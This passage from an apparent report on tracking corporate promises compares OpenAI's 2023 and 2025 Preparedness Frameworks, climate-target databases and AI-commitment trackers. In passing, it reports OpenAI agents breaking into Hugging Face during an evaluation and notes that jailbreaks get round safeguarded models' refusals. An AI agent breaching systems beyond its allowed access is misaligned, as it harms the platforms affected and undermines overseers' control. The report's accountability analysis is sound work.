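Researchers can study companies' old websites in the same way. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Wayback Machine to mine websites in the social sciences*, used archived sites to measure innovation at 300 small and medium-sized US firms in green industries. They concluded that the work needs both software and human effort. The study of the 320 firms whose 2020 climate targets disappeared used a database instead of archived websites.

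### How often to save a page

Suppose a tracker saves a page every d days, and a company posts a text that stays up for L days, where L is less than d. If the company's timing is unrelated to the tracker's schedule, the text is equally likely to appear at any moment between two copies. The next copy includes it only if it appeared within the L days before that copy, so the chance of catching it is L/d.

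| Copies every | Missed if the text stood for 2 days | 8 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| 90 days | 98% | 91% | 78% |

The interval between copies also limits how precisely a tracker can date a change. If one copy has the old wording and the next has the new, the change happened sometime in the d days between them. Guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most d/2 days, and d/4 on average.

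Precise dates matter when the order of events is in dispute. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic dated the change itself, so the order is clear. Without that date, a tracker would have needed a copy saved during those eight days to show that the change came first. Saving the page every 30 days would have given a 27% chance of having such a copy, while saving it weekly would have guaranteed one.

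An archive that copies a page at irregular intervals misses more short-lived text than its average gap suggests. Suppose the copies from one year leave ten gaps of 18 or 19 days and one of 180 days, for an average of about 33 days. If the copies were evenly spaced, the archive would miss a text that stood for 30 days only about 10% of the time. With the long gap, it would miss it 41% of the time, because a 30-day text that appeared in the first 150 days of that gap would be gone before the next copy. A tracker who relies on the Wayback Machine should check the longest gap before concluding that a page never changed.

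The formula also assumes that every fetch works. If one in ten failed at random, a daily tracker would miss only one in a thousand texts that stayed up for three days. But a site that blocks a crawler on Monday will probably block it on Tuesday too, so real failures tend to happen on consecutive days.

OpenAI's first safety framework was in force for 484 days, so even quarterly copies would have captured it. Daily copies are useful for ordinary web pages, such as lists of voluntary commitments, and for dating changes to any document.

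### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a 27-page document dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, followed on 15 April 2025 with an announcement and a change log of twelve items. OpenAI was open about the revision, but this leaves open whether the log covers the changes that matter.

Comparison software is little help here, because OpenAI reorganised the document and rewrote most of its sentences. It works better to take each promise in the 2023 version, search the 2025 text for its subject, read what OpenAI now promises, and then look for the change in the log. Searches can miss passages because of spelling changes. OpenAI wrote "fine-tuned" in 2023 but "finetuning" in the corresponding 2025 passage on testing, so a search for "fine-tun" finds a footnote and an entry in a table of safeguards but misses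 that passage.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of fine-tuned models | On versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning given as an example, "if the weights will be released" | Not listed |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered deployment, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it | Not listed |
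| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations, at intervals OpenAI sets | Only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants them, and if feasible | Not listed |
| Internal reports | Monthly by default, to an advisory group, leadership and the board | For each covered deployment, to the advisory group | Not listed |
| Limit on deployment | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Removal of the "medium" level, but not of the limit |
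| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | None | Listed as "deprioritize" |
| Persuasion | Tracked as a risk | Handled outside the framework | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked as a risk | An area for research | Listed |
| Rivals that release dangerous models without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions | Listed |

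Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out the change to the tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. In 2023 OpenAI gave this as a reason for such tests, saying it wanted to measure the "worst known case". Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Goldman and Kahn. He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated, which had probably taken a lot of work and which nobody strictly required.

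Adler was right about the text. The 2023 version required tests of fine-tuned variants even for models that customers could reach only through OpenAI's servers, and the 2025 version doesn't. The closest item in the change log is a promise of "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's full abilities, with a mention of "a range of techniques". A reader couldn't learn from the change log or the announcement that OpenAI had dropped the requirement. By the tests in the previous section, OpenAI silently revised this commitment, though it openly announced the wider rewrite.

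OpenAI gave a rationale in the new text, but didn't present it as a reason for a change. It wrote that tests should approximate what an attacker could extract from the model, and that testers should tailor them to the access the attacker is likely to have. Someone who can use a model only through OpenAI's servers can't retrain it freely. OpenAI also still promises to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and it says that opening a model to fine-tuning can bring the model back under review. The argument is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief could fine-tune the model freely, and the tests OpenAI promised in 2023 would have given some idea of the result.

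OpenAI had a better argument for changing its testing schedule. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on compute growth would miss such improvements. OpenAI responded with automated tests that it can run on every covered model, and slower expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things. Even so, OpenAI had promised to test during training and can now choose whether to do so, and it should have listed that change.

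A log entry can be accurate and still mislead, as the deployment limit shows. OpenAI said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. But under the 2023 text, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The corresponding limit for development was "high", which OpenAI (2025) had restated on 7 February in an update for the Paris AI summit, less than ten weeks before the revision.

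The change had less practical effect than some of the reaction implied. Both versions let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough. In 2023 OpenAI judged this by repeating its tests for dangerous abilities on the safeguarded model. In the new log OpenAI called that approach flawed, and critics agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent comparison of the two versions, explains that a safeguarded model usually refuses when a tester asks a dangerous question, but users can get round the refusal with a jailbreak. The new approach of assessing each safeguard separately makes more sense, but it also replaces a score on a published scale with the company's judgement that it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk, which outsiders will find harder to check.

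The same comparison makes a more serious accusation, that OpenAI never kept its 2023 promises to test fine-tuned models and have outside audits. It calls the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest". It gives no evidence for the accusation, so a tracker shouldn't record either promise as missed on this basis alone. If the accusation is true, OpenAI removed the promises after failing to keep them, much as Anthropic extended its testing interval after missing a deadline. The comparison also notes improvements, the main one being that the framework now addresses the risk that a model used inside the company might act against its developers' intentions.

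OpenAI also altered several definitions without listing the changes. Here are two from the thresholds:

- Biological and chemical weapons: in 2023 a model counted as "High" if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat. In 2025 "High" covers only help for novices with known threats, and "Critical" covers only "highly dangerous" new ones. A model that helped an expert create a new but less deadly agent would have been High under the old text and would fall below High under the new one.
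- Cyberattacks: in 2023 one route to "Critical" was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it is enough to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can reach that level sooner, so this change made the framework stricter.

The cyber example is a reason not to assume that every unlisted change weakens a policy. A company may leave a change out of its log because it thinks the change is minor, because the person who wrote the log didn't notice it, or because the change would look bad. Readers can't tell which reason applies from the text alone.

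The change that drew the most public criticism was OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old "Critical" threshold, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, with OpenAI's reasons for dropping the category, and found the reasons unconvincing. An anonymous researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the move was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. People could debate the merits immediately because OpenAI had announced the change.

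### Whether OpenAI has changed the framework since

OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework but does not appear to have published a version 3. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the new document doesn't replace it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s risk tiers include harmful manipulation as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A tracker who watched only the Preparedness Framework would therefore miss that some subjects OpenAI removed from its tracked list in 2025 appear in another of its public documents.

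In August, OpenAI came under pressure to rewrite its framework. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. Separately, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and "will evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

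*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as already rewriting its safety rules. Both also reported that most of the framework dates from 2023, but comparing the versions shows that in 2025 OpenAI kept the basic scheme of "High" and "Critical" levels and replaced most of the thresholds, safeguards and procedures around them.

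On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first "Critical" model for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. It said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance, which closely follows the 2025 definition. Under the 2023 wording, which referred to "all software projects", the same finding might not have been enough by that route. An unlisted edit from April 2025 may have helped decide, sixteen months later, which rules applied to one of the company's most capable models.

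The latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 10 November don't include a new version of the framework, and neither do the section headings of *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November overview of its safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", but Astra reached that level before an update. An expectation is weaker than a commitment, so the tracker should note this without marking a commitment as missed.

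Version 2 contains two firmer rules. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, but comparing versions wouldn't reveal a review that changed nothing. It also promised to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and let other work continue under new controls. Text comparison can't settle whether that satisfied the rule, because the answer depends on what OpenAI did. Trackers can save, hash and deposit version 2 now, so that the next comparison doesn't depend on OpenAI keeping the file online.

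### How copies and comparisons fail

Many websites send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that fills it in. A tracker that downloads the page without running the script saves only the nearly empty page. Copies of OpenAI's posts from August 2026 contain the articles but still show "Loading…" under the headline, where a script should have replaced it. On another site, the article itself might be missing. A tracker can avoid this by opening each page in an automated browser, waiting for the script to finish, and saving both the text and an image of the result.

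A company can replace a PDF with a new file under the same name without changing the web page that links to it, so a tracker that watches only the page will miss the replacement. Hashing the PDF catches it but also produces false alarms, because exporting an unchanged document again usually alters metadata such as the creation time. Trackers therefore need to hash the extracted text too.

Text extraction can introduce errors. One extracted copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework lost its linked phrases, so a sentence about the company's duty to humanity reads "OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to and we are committed". The missing word appears among other fragments lower on the page. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds a plain-text copy of the same framework with those phrases intact. But in places that copy has "Al", with a lower-case L, for "AI", and AGORA warns that it may omit footnotes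 and tables. A program comparing the two copies would report many differences even though the document is the same. Trackers should extract both versions with the same software and check any important difference against the original PDF.

Moved pages are a bigger problem because they trigger no alert. OpenAI posted version 2 at a new address, so a tracker that watched only the 2023 file would have recorded no edit. A fixed list of addresses would also have missed the governance document from May 2026. It helps to watch the company's news page and to check indexes that other people maintain, such as METR's list of safety policies.

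Some sites block automated visitors, often to stop AI companies from collecting their text or to reduce the load on their servers, and return an error or a CAPTCHA instead of the page. Tracking software that saves this response as the new version can wrongly report that the company has deleted its policy. To avoid this, the software can flag any sudden fall in a document's length so that a person can check the page in an ordinary browser. A gap in an archive doesn't show that a page was missing, and anyone who treats gaps as proof of removal will eventually accuse a company wrongly.

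Companies also make promises outside the web pages on a tracker's list. Jack Clark's reply about the White House commitments and the text of the 2026 accord both appeared as social media posts. A tracker has to add such statements by hand and should save the original, because second-hand accounts can change the meaning. For example, OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use when they run. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which sounds like a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

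Finally, trivial edits can hide important ones. Open Terms Archive recorded that TikTok revised seven kinds of US policy document on 23 January 2026, after transferring its US operations to a new company. Many of the edits only reflected the new company or the split between US and global terms, and a reader could miss a change among them that took away a user's right. Software can filter out differences that only replace one company name with another, which leaves a much shorter list for a person to read.

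## Databases of commitments and the targets that disappear from them

Comparing saved copies of a policy shows which words a company changed, but not that a deadline has passed or that the company never mentioned the result. To track these, people need a database in which every promise has its own record, with an owner, a deadline and a status that somebody has to fill in.

Whole documents are too large a unit for tracking commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) broke AI companies' safety frameworks into individual commitments and found 61 in a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's RSP. Companies also make promises outside their policies. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed that for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, it would write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.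 A tracker who only compared versions of the RSP could easily have missed that promise, and would then have had no reason to look for the report.

### What a record contains

A good record lets a reader check a promise without asking the person who filed the record. The example in the table below is a small promise by Anthropic. The company trains its Claude models on a document called Claude's Constitution, which describes how they should behave, and publishes a version of it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep the public version up to date.

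| Field | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company that has to act, with any earlier or later names | Anthropic |
| Exact words | The full sentence, quoted (shortened in this example) | "to match the most recent trained-on Constitution within 90 days" |
| Strength | How firmly the company binds itself | "We plan to"; Anthropic does not treat Roadmap goals as hard commitments |
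| Scope | The models, products or emissions it covers | Models trained on an updated Constitution, including those used only inside the company |
| Deadline or trigger | A date, or the event that starts the clock | 90 days after Anthropic deploys such a model |
| Source | Address, date, saved copy and hash | Frontier Safety Roadmap, 19 October 2026 |
| Evidence needed | What would settle whether the company kept it | Which version of the Constitution Anthropic used to train each model |
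| Conduct | Kept, missed, impossible to verify or not yet due | Impossible to verify |
| Text | Unchanged, revised, replaced or dropped, and how openly | Openly revised |
| History | Every earlier wording and status, with dates | 10 July 2026: new trigger. 19 October 2026: Anthropic retired the wider goal and kept this part |

The history field matters most here. Before 10 July, Anthropic planned to update the public document within 90 days of relevant internal updates. It then changed the trigger to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and described this as clarifying the language. If Anthropic rewrote the Constitution internally on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the public version would be due by 30 May under the old wording and by 30 August under the new. If Anthropic never deployed the model, the new wording would not require an update. The new wording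 may be what the company meant all along, but the change loosens the promise and is material by the test used earlier.

Anthropic wrote in October that it had kept the Constitution up to date and public. Outsiders know when it releases models to customers, but not which version of the Constitution each model was trained on, so the fair label for now is "impossible to verify".

The exact wording matters because many AI commitments are loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them. Quoting such commitments in a database doesn't make them clearer, but it avoids making them sound firmer than they were.

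Records become more useful when a tracker links them. xAI and the other companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to be open about any changes to their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". Zhu found five versions of xAI's framework and no public account of any of the four revisions. Together, though not separately, these facts suggest that xAI missed a commitment it made in Seoul, at least if any of the revisions changed its approach to the subjects the commitments cover.

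### How three climate databases fill their records

CDP gets its records from a yearly questionnaire in which it asks companies, "Did you have an emissions target that was active in the reporting year?" A company that answers yes gives the type of target, the scope, the end year and its progress as a percentage. Companies usually answer by July or August about their previous financial year. Investors signed up with CDP get the answers around October, and they received the 2020 results on 11 October 2021.

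This design makes it easy for a target to disappear unnoticed. A company can list a 2020 target on its forms for three years, then leave it off the fourth year's form, which will contain no note that the target ever existed. Somebody has to compare several years of answers to notice the omission.

The SBTi, which validates companies' targets, handles this better. A company that commits to setting a target has 24 months to submit one for validation, and the SBTi lists it as committed on a public dashboard in the meantime. If the company misses the deadline, the SBTi changes the label to "commitment removed". In early 2024 more than 200 companies had that label, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart.

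The label means that a company didn't get a target validated in time, not that it missed an emissions target. Microsoft and Unilever, for instance, still had shorter-term targets that the SBTi had validated, but their longer-term net-zero commitments had lapsed. The company's name stays on the dashboard next to the label, so there is still a record of the lapsed commitment. The SBTi can apply the label without the company admitting anything because it sets the deadline itself. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 11,000 companies had targets or commitments with the SBTi by 2025.

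The report draws on the Net Zero Tracker, a database run by four research groups. It covers countries, regions, cities, 1,987 large listed companies and 100 private ones. The team uses only public information, partly to encourage openness. Software searches websites, and hundreds of volunteers look for and read documents in a range of languages. They record whether an organisation has a net-zero target, which emissions it covers, and whether it has interim goals and a published plan. The team updates the database continuously and deposits a dated copy of the report's data in Zenodo, a public research archive.

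In September 2025 the Tracker recorded net-zero targets for 1,245 of the listed companies, up from 1,144 a year earlier and 417 in December 2020. Of the 1,245, 90 met its minimum requirements for a credible target. The Tracker records whether a company has a target and how complete the target is, but not whether the company is making progress towards it.

Straub and colleagues explain that a target can appear in the database or vanish from it either because the organisation changed its position or because the team collected better data, for example by recruiting more people or covering more languages. Some of the 101 companies added between 2024 and 2025 may therefore have had targets for years. The team also didn't regularly update its entries for private companies until 2025, so older ones could be out of date.

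### What happened to the targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu lined up companies' reports to CDP, as the database's design requires, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2025). Their study is the source of the 320 disappeared targets mentioned earlier. They took the targets reported for financial years from 2010 onwards and picked out those due to end in 2020.

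The study included a target only if it covered more than 80% of the company's base-year emissions in its scope, ran for more than three years, and concerned Scope 1 or Scope 2. Where a company had several targets of the same type and scope, the study used the largest. It excluded companies that had stopped responding to CDP altogether. This left 1,041 firms, which emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of Scope 1 greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

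The authors sorted each target as follows:

1. Find the last year in which the firm reported on the target.
2. If the firm gave its progress as 100% or its status as "achieved" in that year, the target was achieved.
3. If it didn't, and the last report was in 2021, when firms reported their 2020 results, the target failed.
4. If it didn't, and the last report was before 2021, the target disappeared.

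A target has disappeared if, for example, a firm announced it in 2016 for 2020, reported progress in 2017 and 2018, and said nothing about it from 2019 on.

The results are per firm. A firm counted as "failed" if any of its targets failed, "achieved" if at least one was achieved and none failed, and "disappeared" if all of them had disappeared.

| Outcome | Firms | Share | Issued a press release on the outcome | Had media coverage of the outcome |
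|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

If a database omitted the targets that disappeared, it would show 633 successes out of 721 firms, or 88%, which is much too high. Most firms with absolute targets had kept reporting their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could compare the 2020 emissions of those whose targets disappeared with what they had promised. They found that 63.2% would have missed. They couldn't do the same for intensity targets because they lacked figures for output or revenue. If 63.2% of all 320 firms whose targets disappeared had missed, the number of misses would rise by about 202, from 88 to roughly 290, and the success rate would fall to about 72%.

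Counting only failures can make an industry's record look better than it is. In the carbon-heavy energy industry, only two firms counted as failed, but about 39% had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector.

The count of 320 firms may be too low. A firm that achieved one target and let another disappear counts as "achieved", and the study leaves out firms that stopped answering CDP. Most of those probably stopped after events such as mergers, but a firm with an embarrassing target could have left too. The count may also be too high, because some of the 320 may have published their results in a sustainability report. The study checked those reports only for firms that failed their targets. Any such disclosure was low-profile, since none of the 320 issued a press release about the outcome.

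### Why some targets disappeared

The remaining 36.8% of the disappeared firms with absolute targets would have reached them. It seems odd for a company to stop reporting on a target it is about to meet. Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 firms silently removed a target they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one ending later.

The evidence fits a mixture of firms that gave up on their targets and firms that didn't. On average, the firms that disappeared cut their emissions about as fast as those that achieved their targets, which would be surprising if they had all given up. But they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, measured against a straight line from the start of the target to its end. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of them stopped reporting in 2020.

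Finnair's 17% target seems to have been replaced by its promises for 2025 and 2045. Such a change can be sincere, since a firm that is nearly at its target by 2018 has good reason to aim higher. The firm also gains up to a decade before anyone can check the new target, which a firm in trouble might value even more. However ambitious the new promise is, a tracker can't tell from it which kind of firm made it. The safe procedure is to label the old text "replaced" and still give the old target a conduct label when its original end year arrives.

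Disclosure laws may not stop firms from letting their targets disappear. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of firms had targets that disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. The study suggests that under greater pressure, letting a target disappear harms a firm less than missing it in public. It also raises the possibility that firms elsewhere were reporting achievements of lower quality. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations or rule out other differences between the countries.

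### Who admitted missing a target

The 88 failed firms were the relatively honest ones, since they had at least told CDP that they hadn't reached 100%. Most were less forthcoming with the public. Sustainability reports could be found for 78 of them, and 26 of these acknowledged the failure. Sixteen used plain words such as "failed" or "missed", while in the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result to see it.

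The media covered three of the 88 firms that missed their targets: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the failure in their own reports. The search for news stories relied on words in headlines, so it may have missed articles that mentioned a failed target further down, but the same search found coverage of 48 firms that met their targets. Investors and ESG raters hardly reacted to failures either.

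So journalists apparently learned about failures from the companies that admitted them. In a database with a deadline field, each commitment comes up for review on the promised date, whether or not the company mentions it. CDP had the information to do this for all 320 firms, since earlier forms gave the target, the end year and the progress figures, but the form for 2021 relied on companies to mention their old targets.

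### When a database rewrites its own past

Data providers, like companies, sometimes change the record. ESG rating agencies sell scores for companies' environmental, social and governance performance, and researchers use past scores to study, for example, whether well-rated companies make better investments. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, in *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), compared two copies of Refinitiv's data downloaded at different times and found that Refinitiv had made widespread changes to the scores it gave the same companies for the same past years.

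The changes were large enough to alter a research finding: companies with higher scores had performed better on the stock market in the later copy, but not in the earlier one. The study also found that Refinitiv was still changing old scores, so the changes weren't limited to a single overhaul. A provider can have a good reason to recalculate, such as a better method, but a customer who sees only the latest scores can't tell what the original ones were.

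Jiang and colleagues used Refinitiv's scores, among others, to test whether ratings fell after a company missed its target. Anyone who repeats the analysis with newly downloaded scores may get different values for the same years.

A database of commitments has the same weakness if its maintainers overwrite old entries. If a volunteer changes a company's status from "no target" to "net zero by 2050", the company may have made the promise that week, or in 2021 in a report that nobody had translated. The maintainers may also have changed their rule about what counts as a target. The Net Zero Tracker has begun to change its rule for countries. It used to classify a country's target as proposed mainly because the country belonged to the Climate Ambition Alliance, a group of governments that support net zero. It is now moving to the plans that countries submit to the UN, so a country could lose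 its entry without having done anything.

A database can keep a record of dropped targets by adding a new line for every change and never deleting the old one. Each line needs the date the company acted, the date the database's maintainers learned of it, and a note on whether the company or the maintainers caused the change. The two dates can differ. For example, Anthropic's archive of Roadmap updates dates the completion of its goal for finding jailbreaks to 6 October 2026, but the Roadmap's own list of updates puts it under 19 October.

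A link to the company's website can't replace this history, because the company can change or remove the text. Zhu found nine cases in which AI companies had replaced a framework file with changed text under the same address or version label. A record that quoted the first text and linked to the address would now lead to a different text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it publishes to meet legal requirements, has a change log describing four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changes it describes. Of the 52 files in Zhu's collection, 14 came from the Internet Archive, and Zhu couldn't retrieve three other versions known to have existed.

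### Databases of AI commitments

AI has no equivalent of CDP, which has thousands of companies fill in the same form every year. Small nonprofits and individuals keep the records of AI companies' safety commitments, and they differ considerably in what they include.

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that noticed the White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's website, built the Seoul Commitment Tracker. It graded the sixteen companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and came out just after their deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

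METR's index of published frameworks, by contrast, includes Meta's. The two databases differ because METR lists a policy if a company has published one, while the Midas Project judged whether the company had done everything it promised. Both criteria are reasonable, but the same document can count as "published" in one database and "fell short" in the other, so a reader who sees only one will miss part of the company's record.

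According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller one in August, six months after the deadline. An index of documents lists xAI alongside companies that were on time. A record that included the deadline and the history of each document would also show that xAI was late.

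The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records whether each company has put its framework into practice, which METR's index does not. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, found that Anthropic had "substantially implemented" its framework and that OpenAI's implementation was in progress. The extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear. Anthropic's status came from the company's own answers to a survey, so this field has the same weakness as CDP's data. The field is still worth including, even when the entry is "not clear".

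AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, took a broader approach. The site collected information about what AI companies should do for safety and what they were doing. It listed their commitments on a page separate from its scorecard and invited readers to report anything missing. Stein-Perlman also argued that companies should distinguish their plans from binding commitments, a distinction that the "strength" field in the record above is meant to capture. He also listed useful commitments that no company had made. Comparing company documents could not produce such a list, because those commitments would not appear in them.

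ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. ControlAI campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of the entries aren't commitments in the sense used here. One entry contrasts a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could cause large-scale destruction within a few years, with lobbying against enforcing safety standards in California. The criticism may be fair, but the warning isn't a promise that anyone could mark as kept or missed.

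Zhu's collection, the most detailed, holds 43 versions of twelve companies' frameworks, with a hash for each file, and 710 records that trace commitments from one version to the next. Zhu classifies each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. Each record contains the exact words from both versions, the reasoning behind the classification and, for material changes, any sentence in which the company disclosed the change. "Relocated" is a useful addition to the labels in this report's second section because it covers a promise that remains only in another document or as a recommendation.

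Of the changes that Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not identify 64% of material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one that gives credit for mentioning the subject without saying what changed. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 records, and no one else coded the records independently. Later runs with the same model largely agreed with one another, but they would share any systematic mistakes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the existence of many undisclosed changes.

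| Database | Who maintains it | Updates | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments page | AI Lab Watch, one unfunded person | No schedule, though he intended to keep it up to date | Depends on one person's time; check the date of each entry |
| Index of frameworks | METR | No fixed schedule | Behind on at least one policy in June 2026 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Meant to follow new and changed policies | Best treated as a record of February 2025 |
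| Watchtower | The Midas Project | As it finds changes and violations | Active in 2026 |
| Framework corpus | Zhu | One release | Fixed in September 2026 |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic | Six dates from April to October 2026 | Last updated 19 October 2026 |

In June 2026 METR's *Published company policies*, the main list in its index, still gave version 3.1 of Anthropic's RSP, although Anthropic had issued two newer versions. A reader who relied on the list would have missed the new threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though one late entry isn't evidence of neglect.

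The Seoul Commitment Tracker may no longer be updated. When the Midas Project described its continuing work in 2026, it named Watchtower, a dashboard that logs changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and didn't mention the older tracker. The tracker's February 2025 results are still a valuable record of who met the deadline, but they don't reliably show the companies' current status. xAI, for one, has published a framework since then.

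Most of these projects have no rule about when they must check an entry again. A simple fix would be to show a "last checked" date beside each record, separate from the date of the last change. An entry unchanged since March is much more useful if somebody checked it yesterday than if nobody has opened it since.

### Anthropic's record of its own goals

Anthropic's Roadmap is unusual because the company keeps its own log of what happened to its promises. The page lists twelve updates, and an archive holds the earlier goals. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic describes the goals as "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic also says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them.

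Several goals turned out well. Anthropic finished a report on data retention on 29 March and promised that within six weeks it would either publish a follow-up goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, five days before the deadline, it announced that it wouldn't publish one because it thought other internal processes would move the work forward. In October it gave figures for its goal on finding jailbreaks. Across eight test questions and three generations of its safeguards, its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other.

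The "moonshot R&D" goal has a more complicated history. These are research projects on unusually strict security, and the original goal was only to launch them:

- **2 April 2026:** Anthropic recorded the launch as complete, having chosen two projects and started work. It set more detailed goals for them.
- **5 May:** It moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, ten days before the phase was due, to put the resources into a wider effort to improve security.
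- **29 July:** It corrected the page, which had wrongly given the new deadline as 15 September.
- **19 October:** It reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of one project and all of the other.

An outsider who saved the page in June and again in October would have found two different deadlines, neither of them the original. According to the log, one was a typing error and the real delay was four and a half months. Anthropic explained the delay and said what it was doing instead, which is much more than most of the 320 firms did.

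The final entry is harder to classify. In the project on extreme security, Anthropic built prototypes of isolated computer systems but "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". Whether it met the goal depends on whether the original wording required those controls, so a tracker should check the archived text before accepting "broadly achieved". Anthropic also posted the result 19 days after the deadline, so anyone who checked the page in between would have found an overdue goal with no outcome listed.

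The goal on Claude's Constitution ended less neatly. Anthropic wrote in October that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely running a check on samples of its training data, which had found nothing that other reviews missed. Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it thought about which goals would work best. It recorded each step and gave a reason, but a reader who looked only at the current goals would find the 90-day promise about the public document and little sign of the rest.

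Anthropic controls both the goals and the log, so outside trackers still need to keep their own copies. Anthropic has also removed details from the public Roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. Its largest security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and outsiders would need the full list to count how many it had achieved.

Two policy goals will be easier to check. Anthropic is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027 it is to publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Anthropic can therefore drop the second proposal without breaking its commitment, but only if it publishes its reasons.

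## Scoring companies against a rubric

A database shows what became of each promise, but it's hard to tell from one which of sixteen companies has done the most of what it promised. To compare companies, researchers turn promises into narrow questions, called indicators, and score the answers. A rubric is the full set of indicators, with rules for evidence, scoring and weighting.

Suppose a company promises to "do its part to meet the Paris climate goals". Nobody can mark that sentence as it stands. Building a rubric around it takes five steps:

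1. Split the promise into questions. Does the company have an emissions target with a baseline and an end year? Does the target cover Scope 3? Did the company publish last year's emissions?
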